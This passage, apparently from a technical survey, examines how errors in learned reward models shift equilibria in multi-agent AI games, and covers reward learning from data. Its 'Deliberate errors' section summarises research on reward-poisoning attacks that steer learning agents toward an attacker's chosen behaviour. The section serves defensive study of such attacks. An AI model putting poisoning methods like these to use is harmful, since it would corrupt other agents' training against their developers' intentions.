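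Correcting the reward models after the collapse doesn't reverse it. With s back at 0, zero effort is still an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by exerting effort alone. To restart effort by changing the rewards, developers would have to overstate s by more than 0.096. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

The collapse can also be slow. If both agents adjust once per round, effort is still above 0.75 after 20 rounds and doesn't reach 0 until just before round 40. If developers correct the rewards while effort is above 0.5, effort climbs back to 1, but a later correction doesn't restore it. So a gradual decline isn't good evidence that the agents are settling at a slightly worse equilibrium.

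### Strongly monotone games

One class of games rules out folds and limits the multiplier. For each agent, take the rate at which its payoff *falls* as it increases its own action, and let F(x) be the list of these rates at the actions x. A game is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if, for all x and y,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖².

Roughly, the condition requires each agent's action to affect its own incentives more than the other agents' actions do. The disinfectant market meets it with μ = 1, and the game about hours of record-keeping meets it with μ = 0.1. The game with the fold doesn't meet it, because near an effort of 0.5 each agent responds to a change in the other's effort with a change 1.5 times as large.

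A strongly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, and a short proof limits how far errors can move it. Let x* be the true equilibrium and x̂ the learned one, and let F̂ be the learned version of F. Suppose F and F̂ never differ by more than η in length, and that neither equilibrium is at the edge of the allowed range. Then:

μ‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ (F(x̂) − F(x*)) · (x̂ − x*), because the game is strongly monotone;

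F(x*) = F̂(x̂) = 0, because at an equilibrium no agent gains from a small change;

(F(x̂) − F̂(x̂)) · (x̂ − x*) ≤ η‖x̂ − x*‖, because the gap is at most η.

Combining these steps gives ‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ η/μ. For the clinics, the two sides are equal. An error of 0.1 for each clinic gives η = 0.14, so the bound is 1.4. Each clinic cuts one hour, which is a shift of length 1.4.

The bound requires small errors in the payoffs' gradients (their slopes), not just in the payoffs themselves. Suppose each clinic's reward model adds slightly more than 0.01 to the payoff whenever its agent spends at least 0.2 hours less than its true best response, and subtracts the same amount otherwise. The error is small everywhere, but the reward jumps at that threshold, so its slope is badly wrong there. Each agent now spends 0.2 hours less than its best response to the other. The multiplier turns this into a cut of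 2 hours, and each clinic's payoff falls from 50 to 33.6. The 2ε guarantee still holds, since neither clinic could gain more than about 0.02 by changing its hours alone.

In this game, the largest possible shift is proportional to √ε, so making the payoffs 100 times more accurate reduces it only by a factor of 10. Agents that learn by following the slope of the reward are at greater risk, because they can stop at a false peak. If the single disinfectant company's reward had ripples only 0.01 high but steep enough, its agent could get stuck near an output of 4 and earn 32 instead of 36. Heifetz and colleagues likewise count two payoff functions as close only if their derivatives are close too.

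In a strongly monotone game, correcting an error restores the equilibrium, and agents can make the correction while they play. *Distributed computation of equilibria in misspecified convex stochastic Nash games* (Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn, 2013) studies agents whose payoffs depend on an unknown parameter, such as how strongly prices respond to output. At every step, each agent adjusts its action using its current estimate of the parameter, then improves the estimate using separate data. The actions converge to the equilibrium and the estimates to the true parameter. After K steps, the average squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/K, the same rate as when the parameter is known, though with a larger constant. The proof requires the game to be strongly monotone for every possible value of the parameter, not just the true one.

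### Wrong guesses about other agents' objectives

The multiplier also applies when agents know their own payoffs but guess the others'. Ferguson and colleagues, whose work on the gap between predicted and actual costs came up earlier, study games of the same form as the one about record-keeping hours, with any number of agents. If the agents' estimates of b differ by at most δ, agent i's actual cost exceeds its prediction by at most

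δ‖b‖ Σ‖Bᵢⱼ‖ / σ²,

where b is agent i's own estimate, the sum runs over the other agents, and σ is the smallest singular value of I − B (the least that I − B can stretch a vector of length 1). For the two clinics, σ is 0.1, so dividing by σ² multiplies the rest by 100. With a slope of 0.99 it would multiply the rest by 10,000. The square appears because the multiplier acts twice: it enlarges both the other agents' unexpected shift and the action whose value depends on that shift.

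This affects which agents are most important to understand. In an example with ten agents, Ferguson and colleagues had agent 4 overestimate one other agent's entry in b by 1. When the mistake concerned agent 5, the most influential by a standard measure of network centrality, agent 4's cost exceeded its prediction by 3.11. The gap was larger, at 3.78, when the mistake concerned agent 3, which is less central. The gap depends on how much the agents' effects on the network overlap, which the standard measure doesn't capture.

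In these games, each agent plans once and never revises. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis for Objective Misspecifications Among Model Predictive Game Controllers* (Yıldırım and Ferguson, 2026) studies agents that keep replanning, as self-driving cars or racing drones might. At each step, an agent observes the system's state, computes an equilibrium for the next few steps using its guesses about the others' objectives, and takes the first action of its own plan. The paper gives a condition under which the system settles at a single state from any starting point, even though the agents' guesses are wrong. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since some of the simulated systems settled without meeting it. In another simulation, two agents failed to settle a system that, by its equations, would have come to rest without any control.

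Even when the system settles, wrong guesses can shift its resting state. The formula for this shift again contains the inverse of I minus a matrix of responses, which here describes how the agents' plans react to the state and how the state reacts to their actions. The formula applies only if the inverse exists, which it does not at a fold. In a two-agent example, Yıldırım and Ferguson started with the second agent assuming the objectives that the first agent used, then changed the assumed objectives in equal steps. Each step moved the resting state by more than the previous step had.

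## Doubt about what other agents are rewarded for

An agent can know its own reward exactly and still be unsure about the rewards of others. The agents that Ferguson and colleagues study treat their guesses about each other as facts. An agent that allows for the chance that its guess is wrong also has to consider what the others believe about its reward, what they think it believes about theirs, and so on. These beliefs about beliefs can determine the outcome even when every agent is almost certain of all the rewards.

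Suppose the agents of two clinics, North and South, each decide whether to invest in a shared laboratory. An agent that invests receives a reward of θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if it invests alone, and an agent that does not invest receives 0.

| | South: Invest | South: Don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Invest** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **North: Don't invest** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents know θ, each does better by investing when θ is above 1 and by not investing when θ is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which both agents invest and one in which neither does, and both clinics prefer the first.

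### The email game

Suppose θ is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only North's agent finds out which. If θ is 0.4, North's computer automatically emails South's. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, but each message has a 1% chance of being lost. When a message is lost, the exchange stops and the agents decide. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) introduced this kind of problem, and the payoffs here come from a version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007).

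When θ is 0.4, the computers send 100 messages on average. Both agents then know that the laboratory is worth having, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet neither invests:

- If θ is −0.4, North doesn't invest, because it would lose money whatever South did.
- If South receives no message, it is 99% sure that θ is −0.4, so it doesn't invest either.
- If North sends a message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation failed. The message had to arrive before a confirmation could fail, so the first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. In that case South doesn't invest. Investing therefore pays North at most 0.4 − 0.5025, which is negative.
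- If South has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, it faces the same odds about North, and the argument repeats for every longer exchange.

More reliable email doesn't help, because the chance that an agent's own last message failed is always above 1/2, and a laboratory worth 0.4 doesn't justify that risk. If the good value of θ were 0.6 instead, the third step would fail and the agents could invest after a single confirmed message.

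A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement that θ is 0.4 would create common knowledge and make it an equilibrium again for both agents to invest, but even a very long exchange of emails would not.

### Two slightly different estimates

Separate reward models can create the same difficulty without any emails. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied what they called global games, in which each agent has its own noisy estimate of the payoffs. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain this result using the investment game. Each of the two agents sees an estimate x, equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. These agents take into account that their estimates may differ, whereas the clinics that chose different suppliers each treated their own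 estimate as shared.

If every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, an agent with estimate x expects θ to be x on average. It expects the other agent's estimate to be near x too, with a standard deviation of √2·σ. We set σ = 0.1 and can then rule out choices one step at a time.

An agent whose estimate is below 0 doesn't invest, since it expects a loss even if the other agent invests too. An agent with an estimate of 0.1 doesn't invest either. There is a 24% chance that the other agent's estimate is below 0, so investing pays at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14 on average. The same calculation rules out investing for every estimate below 0.148, the point where the estimate equals the chance that the other agent's estimate is below 0.

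Both agents can now take it that neither invests below 0.148. This makes investing riskier for an agent just above that point and rules out every estimate below 0.245. Further rounds raise the limit to 0.314, then 0.363. In general, if nobody invests below k, the next limit is the x that solves

x = Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The limit stops rising only when x = k, which gives k = Φ(0) = 1/2. An agent exactly at the limit thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it.

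The same argument works downward from 1. An agent whose estimate is above 1 always invests, which makes investing safe above 0.852, then above 0.755, and so on down to 1/2. The only remaining strategy is to invest when the estimate is above 1/2 and not when it is below. Less noise makes each step smaller (the first reaches only 0.027 when σ = 0.01) but doesn't change the threshold. Morris and Shin show that other smooth prior distributions of θ give almost the same threshold when σ is small.

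So if θ is 0.4 and σ is 0.01, the clinics almost certainly don't invest, and each gets 0 instead of 0.4. Reducing the noise further doesn't reduce this loss. Both agents can be very confident about θ and about each other's confidence, and still not invest. If σ is 0.006 and both estimates are 0.4, each agent is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is that sure, and so on for ten levels.

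Morris and Shin point out that an agent can reach the cutoff of 1/2 by following a very simple rule, without unlimited powers of reasoning. Suppose there are many agents and investing pays θ − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. An agent that treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely expects x − 1/2 from investing, so it invests when x is above 1/2.

Sharing the estimates can solve the problem, but only if the agents report them honestly. Morris and Shin discuss a variant in which each clinic gets a small extra payoff whenever the other invests. If the extra payoff is negative or zero, it is an equilibrium for the agents to report honestly and then make the efficient choice. If it is positive, each agent wants the other to invest even when it doesn't plan to invest itself, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Public information can also bring back several equilibria.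 As *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* explains, market prices reveal some of what traders know privately, so more accurate private estimates also make the public information more accurate.

### Which equilibria survive small doubts

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, consider a different kind of doubt, in which the payoffs are almost certainly the expected ones but have a small chance of being completely different. An equilibrium is robust if, when that chance is small enough, the game with doubt has an equilibrium with nearly the same behavior, whatever the agents know about the unlikely cases.

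Almost every game with two agents and two actions each has exactly one equilibrium that survives. If the game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, the risk-dominant one survives. In the investment game, that means investing when θ is above 1/2. In the bulk-order game from the first section, the surviving equilibrium is the worse one, where both clinics buy alone. Pooling is an agent's best choice only if it assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the other pooling, while buying alone requires a probability of only 1/3 that the other buys alone.

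More generally, Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium survives if these required probabilities, pᵢ for agent i, add up to less than 1. If the chance of different payoffs is ε, some equilibrium of the game with doubt has all agents playing their original actions with probability at least

1 − ε(1 − min pᵢ)/(1 − Σpᵢ).

For buying alone, the fraction multiplying ε is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, so with a 1% doubt, there is still an equilibrium in which both agents buy alone at least 98% of the time. Pooling has no such guarantee. For some patterns of belief, even a one-in-a-million chance that an agent has a different reward makes both agents always buy alone, and welfare falls from 20 to 12. The condition is harder to meet with more agents. With ten agents, the required probabilities must average less than 0.1.

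Some games have no equilibrium that survives doubt about other agents' rewards, even when their only equilibrium is strict. In one example, three players in a circle each choose heads, tails or a safe option with a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 for differing from the previous player's side, −1 for matching it, and 0 if the previous player plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. Its margin is 1/4, so it survives every payoff error up to 1/8.

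Suppose that in rare cases player 3 has a reward that makes heads its best choice whatever the others do. If player 1 sees something that makes it at least 2/3 sure of this, it expects at least 1/3 from tails and stops playing safe. Player 2 then prefers heads if it thinks player 1 is probably playing tails for this reason, and player 3 prefers tails in response to player 2 even when its own reward is normal. Kajii and Morris arrange the players' information so that this reasoning extends to every case, however rare the unusual reward is, and nobody ever plays safe. This raises each player's average reward from 1/4 to about 1/3.

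The chain depends on a particular pattern of information. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives if agents can infer nothing from their own information about what the others have learned. The same holds if the number of distinct cases stays below a fixed limit as the chance of different payoffs shrinks.

### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

An action is rationalizable if it survives when we repeatedly remove every action that isn't a best response to any belief about the other agents' remaining actions. If both agents know that θ is 0.4, investing and not investing are both rationalizable. In the email game, not investing was the only rationalizable action, but under a different story about the emails, only investing is rationalizable.

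Both agents always invest if the alternative value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4 and half of all messages fail. North always invests when θ is 1.2. If South receives no message, it assigns probability 2/3 to θ being 1.2, so it invests too. If North has sent one message and received no reply, it assigns probability 2/3 to South having received nothing and therefore investing. North's expected payoff from investing is then at least 0.4 − 1/3, which is positive, so it invests. The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange. After a long exchange, both know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, just as they do in the version where nobody invests.

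Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, for any rationalizable action in a finite game and any number of levels k, there are beliefs that are almost the same as the original ones for the first k levels but make that action the only rationalizable one. This holds as long as each action in the game would be best under some conceivable payoffs, whatever the other players did.

The construction starts with agents that are each certain their payoffs make a particular action best. It then adds an agent that expects to face a mixture of them. This agent knows what each of them will do, so it can forecast their behavior in only one way, and the mixture is chosen to make a given action its unique best response. Each repetition of this step moves the unusual payoffs one level further up the chain of beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

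So an analyst who can measure agents' beliefs only up to some level, however high, can't rule out any rationalizable action. A stricter definition of equilibrium doesn't help, because it would have to select different actions under beliefs the analyst can't tell apart.

### Are such beliefs contrived?

One objection is that the beliefs the argument depends on are very unlikely to arise. In the version where both agents always invest, the argument works only if more than a third of messages fail. If half fail, fewer than one exchange in a thousand goes beyond ten messages. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this matters if the analyst knows how the agents formed their beliefs. If common knowledge of θ was also a real possibility at the start, an analyst who observes many levels of agreement should conclude that common knowledge is almost certainly the explanation. Kajii and Morris's requirement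 that different payoffs be unlikely from the start also excludes the investing version, where θ is 1.2 half the time.

Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations had no such earlier stage. The agents just have certain beliefs, and the email story is a convenient way to describe them. The appropriate view probably depends on where the agents come from. Developers who train many agents in the same way can estimate how often a reward model goes badly wrong, so Kajii and Morris's approach fits. When agents from different organizations meet for the first time, nobody may have a sensible prior over their beliefs.

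Another objection is that real agents don't reason through dozens of levels, so they might act as though the payoffs were common knowledge. Kajii and Morris answer that a simple agent could just as sensibly choose an action that works whatever the details of the others' beliefs. In the bulk-order game, that would again mean buying alone. But limited reasoning can weaken Weinstein and Yildiz's conclusion. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) shows that several actions can stay rationalizable under small changes in belief if agents allow even a slight chance that someone reasons through only finitely many levels.

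### How doubt can sustain cooperation

Suppose North and South play a prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds. In each round, their agents decide whether to share scarce supplies or hoard them. If both share, each gets 1, and if both hoard, each gets 0. An agent that hoards alone gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. If both know all this, they never share. Hoarding is better in the last round, so neither has anything to gain from building trust in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

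Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that a small doubt about a partner's motivation or behavior can change this. Their best-known case is a small chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's previous move. The calculation is easier with a slightly different partner. Suppose North believes there is a 5% chance that South's reward makes it share until North hoards, and then hoard forever. South's reward is in fact the normal one.

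Once either agent hoards, both hoard from then on. If North hoards first, it therefore gets at most 1.5 over the rest of the game. If it instead shares until South hoards, it gets 1 in each of the m remaining rounds when South is the unusual type, and at worst −0.5 in total when South is normal. Its expected payoff is at least

0.05m − 0.95 × 0.5,

which exceeds 1.5 when 40 or more rounds remain. As long as North will also share in the next round, a normal South does better to wait, because hoarding one round later gives it an extra payoff of 1. Both agents therefore share for at least the first 960 rounds.

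A 5% doubt raises each clinic's average payoff from 0 to more than 0.95. The agents may stop sharing in the last 40 rounds, however long the game is. If the doubt is only 2.5%, this period doubles to 80 rounds, so a very small doubt helps only in a very long game. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the theory in experiments with people and found that it appeared to predict their behavior well.

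Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that doubts of this kind can support many other outcomes. If the agents could jointly achieve a set of average payoffs that gives each more than it could secure by itself, some equilibrium comes close to those averages, given enough rounds and a small chance of a suitably chosen unusual partner. In the supply game, for example, South could hoard in every second round while North always shared until near the end. North would average about 0.25, which it would accept because the alternative is 0, and South would average about 1.25.

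In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove a stronger result for games without a final round. For any such payoffs, some small change in the agents' beliefs makes those payoffs the *only* rationalizable ones. This holds even if the change preserves common knowledge of the repeated game's payoffs and of how much the agents discount the future. Small doubts can therefore support cooperation or exploitation, and the size of the doubt doesn't determine which.

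### Rational agents that can't predict each other

Agents can't always resolve these doubts by watching each other over many interactions. Foster and Young prove in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games, perfectly rational agents that are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Their proof adds small random amounts to the payoffs of a game whose only equilibrium requires the agents to choose at random.

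The supplier and the buyer who decides whether to inspect its shipments play a game of this kind. Suppose each payoff shifts by a small random amount before the first round, and each agent learns only its own payoffs. An agent's two actions then almost never have exactly equal expected payoffs, so a rational agent almost always chooses one of them with certainty.

If the buyer correctly predicts a careful shipment, it trusts the supplier. But a supplier that correctly predicts trust sends a careless shipment, so both predictions can't be right if each agent's choice is certain. At first, the buyer may know so little about the supplier's payoffs that both of the supplier's choices seem equally likely. But the payoffs stay the same in every round, so the buyer gradually learns about them from the supplier's choices. As the buyer's predictions improve, it changes its behavior, which gives the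 supplier a reason to change too and makes the predictions wrong. Foster and Young find that the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the true one in a positive fraction of all rounds.

Agents can still do reasonably well without accurate predictions. The learning methods covered by Roughgarden's smoothness bound meet their guarantee without any information about other agents' rewards.

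## Learning several agents' rewards from data

The guarantees so far assume a bound on the error in the learned payoffs. That bound has to come from data, and the number of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of actions. Each agent has its own payoff for each combination, so there are about 98 million payoffs. If each payoff took 1,500 comparisons, roughly the number needed to detect a difference of 0.1 in reward, people would have to make about 150 billion.

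Most of these payoffs don't affect whether a particular combination of actions is an equilibrium. Checking this only requires comparing each agent's action with its four alternatives while the other agents' actions stay fixed. That is 40 payoff differences, or 60,000 human comparisons. But data usually come from how agents or people already behave and rarely include all 40 deviations.

### Three kinds of coverage

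A dataset covers a policy if it contains enough examples of the situations and actions that the policy leads to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three levels of coverage for an equilibrium. The last column gives the number of combinations each level requires in the ten-agent example, if no agent chooses randomly at the equilibrium.

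| Coverage | What the data must include | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium itself | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every deviation by one agent | 41 |
| Uniform | Everything the agents could do | 9,765,625 |

An agent acting alone needs only data that cover one good policy, a condition called single-policy coverage. It can score each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, which gives low scores to policies the data cover poorly. The policy it then chooses is nearly as good as the covered one, even if the data contain little about other policies.

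This doesn't work in a game. Suppose two clinics, North and South, compete for the same patients, and each opens either early or late. The data contain only weeks in which both opened early or both opened late, and the clinics split the patients evenly each time. The table gives North's share in two games that fit these data, one in which patients prefer the clinic that opens early and one (in parentheses) in which they prefer the clinic that opens late.

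| | South: Early | South: Late |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Early** | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (0) |
| **North: Late** | 0 (1) | 0.5 (0.5) |

The only equilibrium in the first game is for both clinics to open early, and in the second it is for both to open late. The data fully cover both equilibria, but more weeks of the same kind of data would never show which game the clinics are playing.

Randomizing doesn't solve the problem. Let p and q be the probabilities that North and South open early. The amounts that the two agents could gain by switching strategies, added together, are

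1 − (p + q)/2 in the first game and (p + q)/2 in the second.

This total is called the Nash gap. Whatever the agents do, the gaps in the two games add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Zhang and colleagues use these payoffs to prove that single-policy coverage is not enough.

### Why one-agent deviations are enough

They also prove that unilateral coverage is enough. For each joint policy s, their method estimates the Nash gap cautiously, using the highest plausible reward for every deviation and the lowest plausible reward for staying at s. It then picks the policy ŝ with the smallest estimate. If s* is the covered equilibrium, then:

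true gap at ŝ ≤ estimated gap at ŝ, because the estimate is cautious;

estimated gap at ŝ ≤ estimated gap at s*, because the method chose ŝ;

estimated gap at s* is small, because the data cover s* and every deviation from it.

The chosen policy is therefore an approximate equilibrium, even if the data are poor almost everywhere else. But finding it requires searching all joint policies, which is impractical in large games.

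The theorem holds even if the covered equilibrium is a bad one. In the bulk-order game, suppose both clinics have always bought alone, apart from a few occasions when one or the other tried pooling. These data cover the equilibrium in which both buy alone, along with each clinic's deviation from it. But they include no case of both clinics pooling, so developers can't learn from them that this would raise welfare from 12 to 20. Unilateral coverage is also hard to check, because developers don't know where the equilibria are until they know the rewards.

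Assumptions about the structure of the rewards can reduce the amount of data needed. Zhang and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a combination missing from the data still counts as covered if other examples determine the weights on its features. For instance, each of the ten agents' payoffs might be a sum of effects from pairs of agents, with one effect for each pair of actions the two agents could take. In that case, 11,250 numbers would replace the 98 million payoffs. If the assumption is wrong, however, the error may be large for the combinations missing from the data.

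### Adding weaker players to the data

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in four simulated tasks. Three come from the Multi-Agent Particle Environments. In Spread, agents spread out to cover landmarks; in Tag, they chase a faster agent; and in Reference, each agent directs its partner to a landmark that the partner doesn't know. The fourth is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

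The researchers trained expert agents and saved some partly trained versions, called rookies. They then recorded games by teams of experts, teams of rookies, teams acting at random, and teams of experts with a single rookie, which supplied the one-agent deviations. A program, rather than people, compared the recorded games according to the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the average scores of agents trained on four equal-sized datasets. Higher scores are better.

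| Recorded games | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of all four kinds | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| 50% experts, 25% one rookie, 25% random | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| 75% experts, 25% random | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Experts only | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In Overcooked, replacing a third of the expert games with games that included one rookie raised the score from 35 to 222, even though it lowered the average quality of play in the data. Scores varied widely between runs, but a second training method gave similar results (50 and 215). In Reference, the results depended on including random games. A reward model trained only on comparisons between expert games gave almost no useful signal, probably because the games were too similar. The choice of data hardly mattered in Spread. In Tag, which demands precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

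Training also included a penalty for actions that were rare in the data. Without this penalty, the Overcooked score was 0 even with the most varied dataset.

These results support the theory only indirectly. All four tasks were cooperative in practice, even Tag, where a fixed, pretrained agent played the prey. The experiments measured team scores, not how much an agent could gain by deviating, so they don't test whether the agents found an equilibrium when their interests conflicted.

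### When some of the comparisons are false

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can rewrite a share c of the data, changing both the recorded behavior and the preferences. A guarantee against such an attacker also covers careless annotators, because the attacker could have made the same changes as they do by mistake.

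With n agents and plenty of data, their bounds on the Nash gap grow as follows:

- Under uniform coverage, the bound is almost proportional to n·c.
- Under unilateral coverage, it is proportional to n·√c.
- If the data cover only the equilibrium, there is no guarantee.

Reducing the false share from 1% to 0.01% therefore cuts the bound by a factor of almost 100 under uniform coverage but only 10 under unilateral coverage. Uniform coverage helps more because it lets the method estimate every weight in the reward function accurately. With unilateral coverage, the method can only ensure that the estimated rewards predict people's choices in the data about as well as the true rewards do. Nobody knows whether a better method could improve on √c.

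The bound for uniform coverage also contains a factor that grows like e^H, where H is the number of steps in the game. With ten steps, it exceeds 22,000, so the guarantee is useful only for short games or when only a tiny share of the data is false. The factor probably arises because people almost always choose the same side when the two sides' total rewards differ greatly, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

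Both methods for finding Nash equilibria search through all joint policies. Nika and colleagues also give a much faster method for finding coarse correlated equilibria. These are a looser kind of correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. This method needs only unilateral coverage, and its bound also grows with √c.

### Inferring rewards from observed play

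Developers can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for rewards that would explain how people or agents behave, instead of asking people to compare outcomes. Even for a single agent, many rewards explain the same behavior, including a constant reward. With several agents, the rewards that explain their behavior can also imply different kinds of games.

Suppose an observer sees both clinics pool in the bulk-order game and assumes that this is an equilibrium. The observer can conclude that neither clinic would gain by buying alone while the other pools. This gives two inequalities, one for each clinic, and the payoffs that don't appear in them could be anything. The two sets of rewards below, one of them in parentheses, both explain why the clinics pool. They come from an example in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025), with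 the actions renamed.

| | South: Pool | South: Alone |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Pool** | 2, 2 (2, 2) | 0, 0 (−1, 2) |
| **North: Alone** | 0, 0 (2, −1) | −1, −1 (−10, −10) |

Under the first set of rewards, pooling is always better, so both clinics buying alone is no longer an equilibrium. Under the second set, one clinic pooling while the other buys alone is an equilibrium, which it is not in the true game. Agents trained on the second set might refuse to pool, hoping the other clinic will give in.

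Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming that the agents' rewards include a bonus for unpredictability, known as entropy regularization. If the bonus is large enough, the equilibrium is unique. Every action also has a positive probability, and how often an agent chooses it reveals something about its payoff. Let d₁ be North's advantage from pooling when South pools, and d₂ its advantage when South buys alone. The true values are 1 and −2. If the bonus has strength 1 and South pools with probability q, North pools with a probability p that satisfies

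ln(p/(1 − p)) = q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₂.

In the only equilibrium of this game, both clinics pool 19.6% of the time, and the equation becomes 0.196d₁ + 0.804d₂ = −1.41. This rules out both sets of rewards in the table, because they would make the left-hand side positive (about 1.2 for the first set and 7.2 for the second). But one equation can't determine two unknowns. The values d₁ = d₂ = −1.41 fit just as well as the true ones, and they make buying alone better whatever South does.

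Observing North with a different partner can provide the missing equation. Suppose North plays the same game with a third clinic, East, which pools 70% of the time, and North pools about 52% of the time. This gives 0.7d₁ + 0.3d₂ = 0.1, and the only solution to both equations is d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −2.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) develop this idea for agents that care about one another. Each agent's reward combines its own interests with those of the others, weighted by how altruistic it is. They prove that observing each agent in two groups can determine its own interests up to a constant, provided the groups behave differently enough. One extra agent is enough to form these groups. In their experiments, agents trained to cooperate using rewards that confused the two parts sometimes became adversarial.

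Inverse reinforcement learning also scales poorly with the number of agents. In Freihaut and Ramponi's bounds, the number of samples grows with the product of the number of actions each agent has, which is the same 9.8 million for ten agents with five actions each. Their bound for regularized games also grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is 1%, this factor is 100 million.

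### Copying an equilibrium directly

Developers could skip learning rewards and train agents to imitate experts who already play an equilibrium, but coverage matters here too. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two-player zero-sum games with a three-state example. In the first state, player 2 chooses whether to move to a quiet state, where nothing happens, or to a contest that player 1 would win by playing well. An expert player 2 avoids the contest, so the data contain no examples of how player 1 should play it. A player 2 that does enter the contest can therefore exploit an agent trained on these data.

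Entering the contest would be a mistake against a real expert, but it may not be one against an imperfect copy. The data must therefore cover deviations that would be mistakes in equilibrium.

Freihaut and colleagues measure the missing coverage with a number C, which compares how often certain deviations could lead to a state with how often that state appears in the data. Any method needs at least on the order of C/g² demonstrations to reduce the Nash gap to g. If one of these deviations always leads to a state that appears in only one of every 1,000 recorded games, C is at least 1,000, so reducing the gap to 0.1 takes at least on the order of 100,000 demonstrations. If C is infinite, as in the example, no amount of data is enough in some games.

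If the learner can ask the expert what it would do in any state the learner visits, the number of questions needed no longer depends on C and grows in proportion to 1/g², which is the best possible rate. The previous best method's bound was proportional to 1/g⁸. At g = 0.1, these expressions are 100 and 100 million, although both bounds also contain large factors that depend on the size of the game.

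### Deliberate errors

Research on reward poisoning studies the smallest change to the rewards that would make agents behave in a chosen way. For a single agent, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) finds that the size of this change depends partly on how much worse the chosen policy is than similar policies under the original rewards.

Similarly, a combination of actions in a game becomes an equilibrium once no agent gains by deviating, so the smallest uniform change to the rewards that makes it one is half the largest gain from deviating. In the bulk-order game, if North pools while South buys alone, North could gain 2 by switching, so a change of 1 would make that outcome an equilibrium.

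Requiring the chosen equilibrium to be the *only* one is more demanding, but it removes any doubt about which equilibrium the agents will reach. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, show exactly when this is possible in two-player zero-sum games. In a game with a single step, both players must use the same number of actions in the chosen equilibrium, and the value of the game must lie strictly between the lowest and highest allowed payoffs. They also show how to find a change close to the smallest one needed. A benevolent designer could, for example, make an unfair game fair.

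*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who can change only the recorded rewards from which agents learn can make a chosen action best for every agent, whatever the others do. Planning the attack on all agents together can require much smaller changes than attacking each agent separately, so people who rely on defenses designed for single agents may underestimate the danger. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can also change the outcome without altering an agent's own rewards, by giving it a false belief about another player's rewards.

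### When the agents' own behavior produces the data

Collecting new comparisons during training, as Mu and colleagues do, creates a loop. The agents' behavior determines the data used to train the reward models, which then determine what the agents do next.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a loop can settle. Each agent considers a set of models of how its actions lead to outcomes, which may not include the true model. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent plays the strategy that is best given its beliefs, and it believes only in the models that best fit the data produced by the agents' behavior, with fit measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the agents keep learning from experience and their behavior converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

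When the set of models includes the true one and only one explanation fits the data, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the set includes the true model but several explanations fit the data, agents can hold false beliefs about actions they never try. If the set doesn't include the true model, agents may keep false beliefs even if they experiment constantly.

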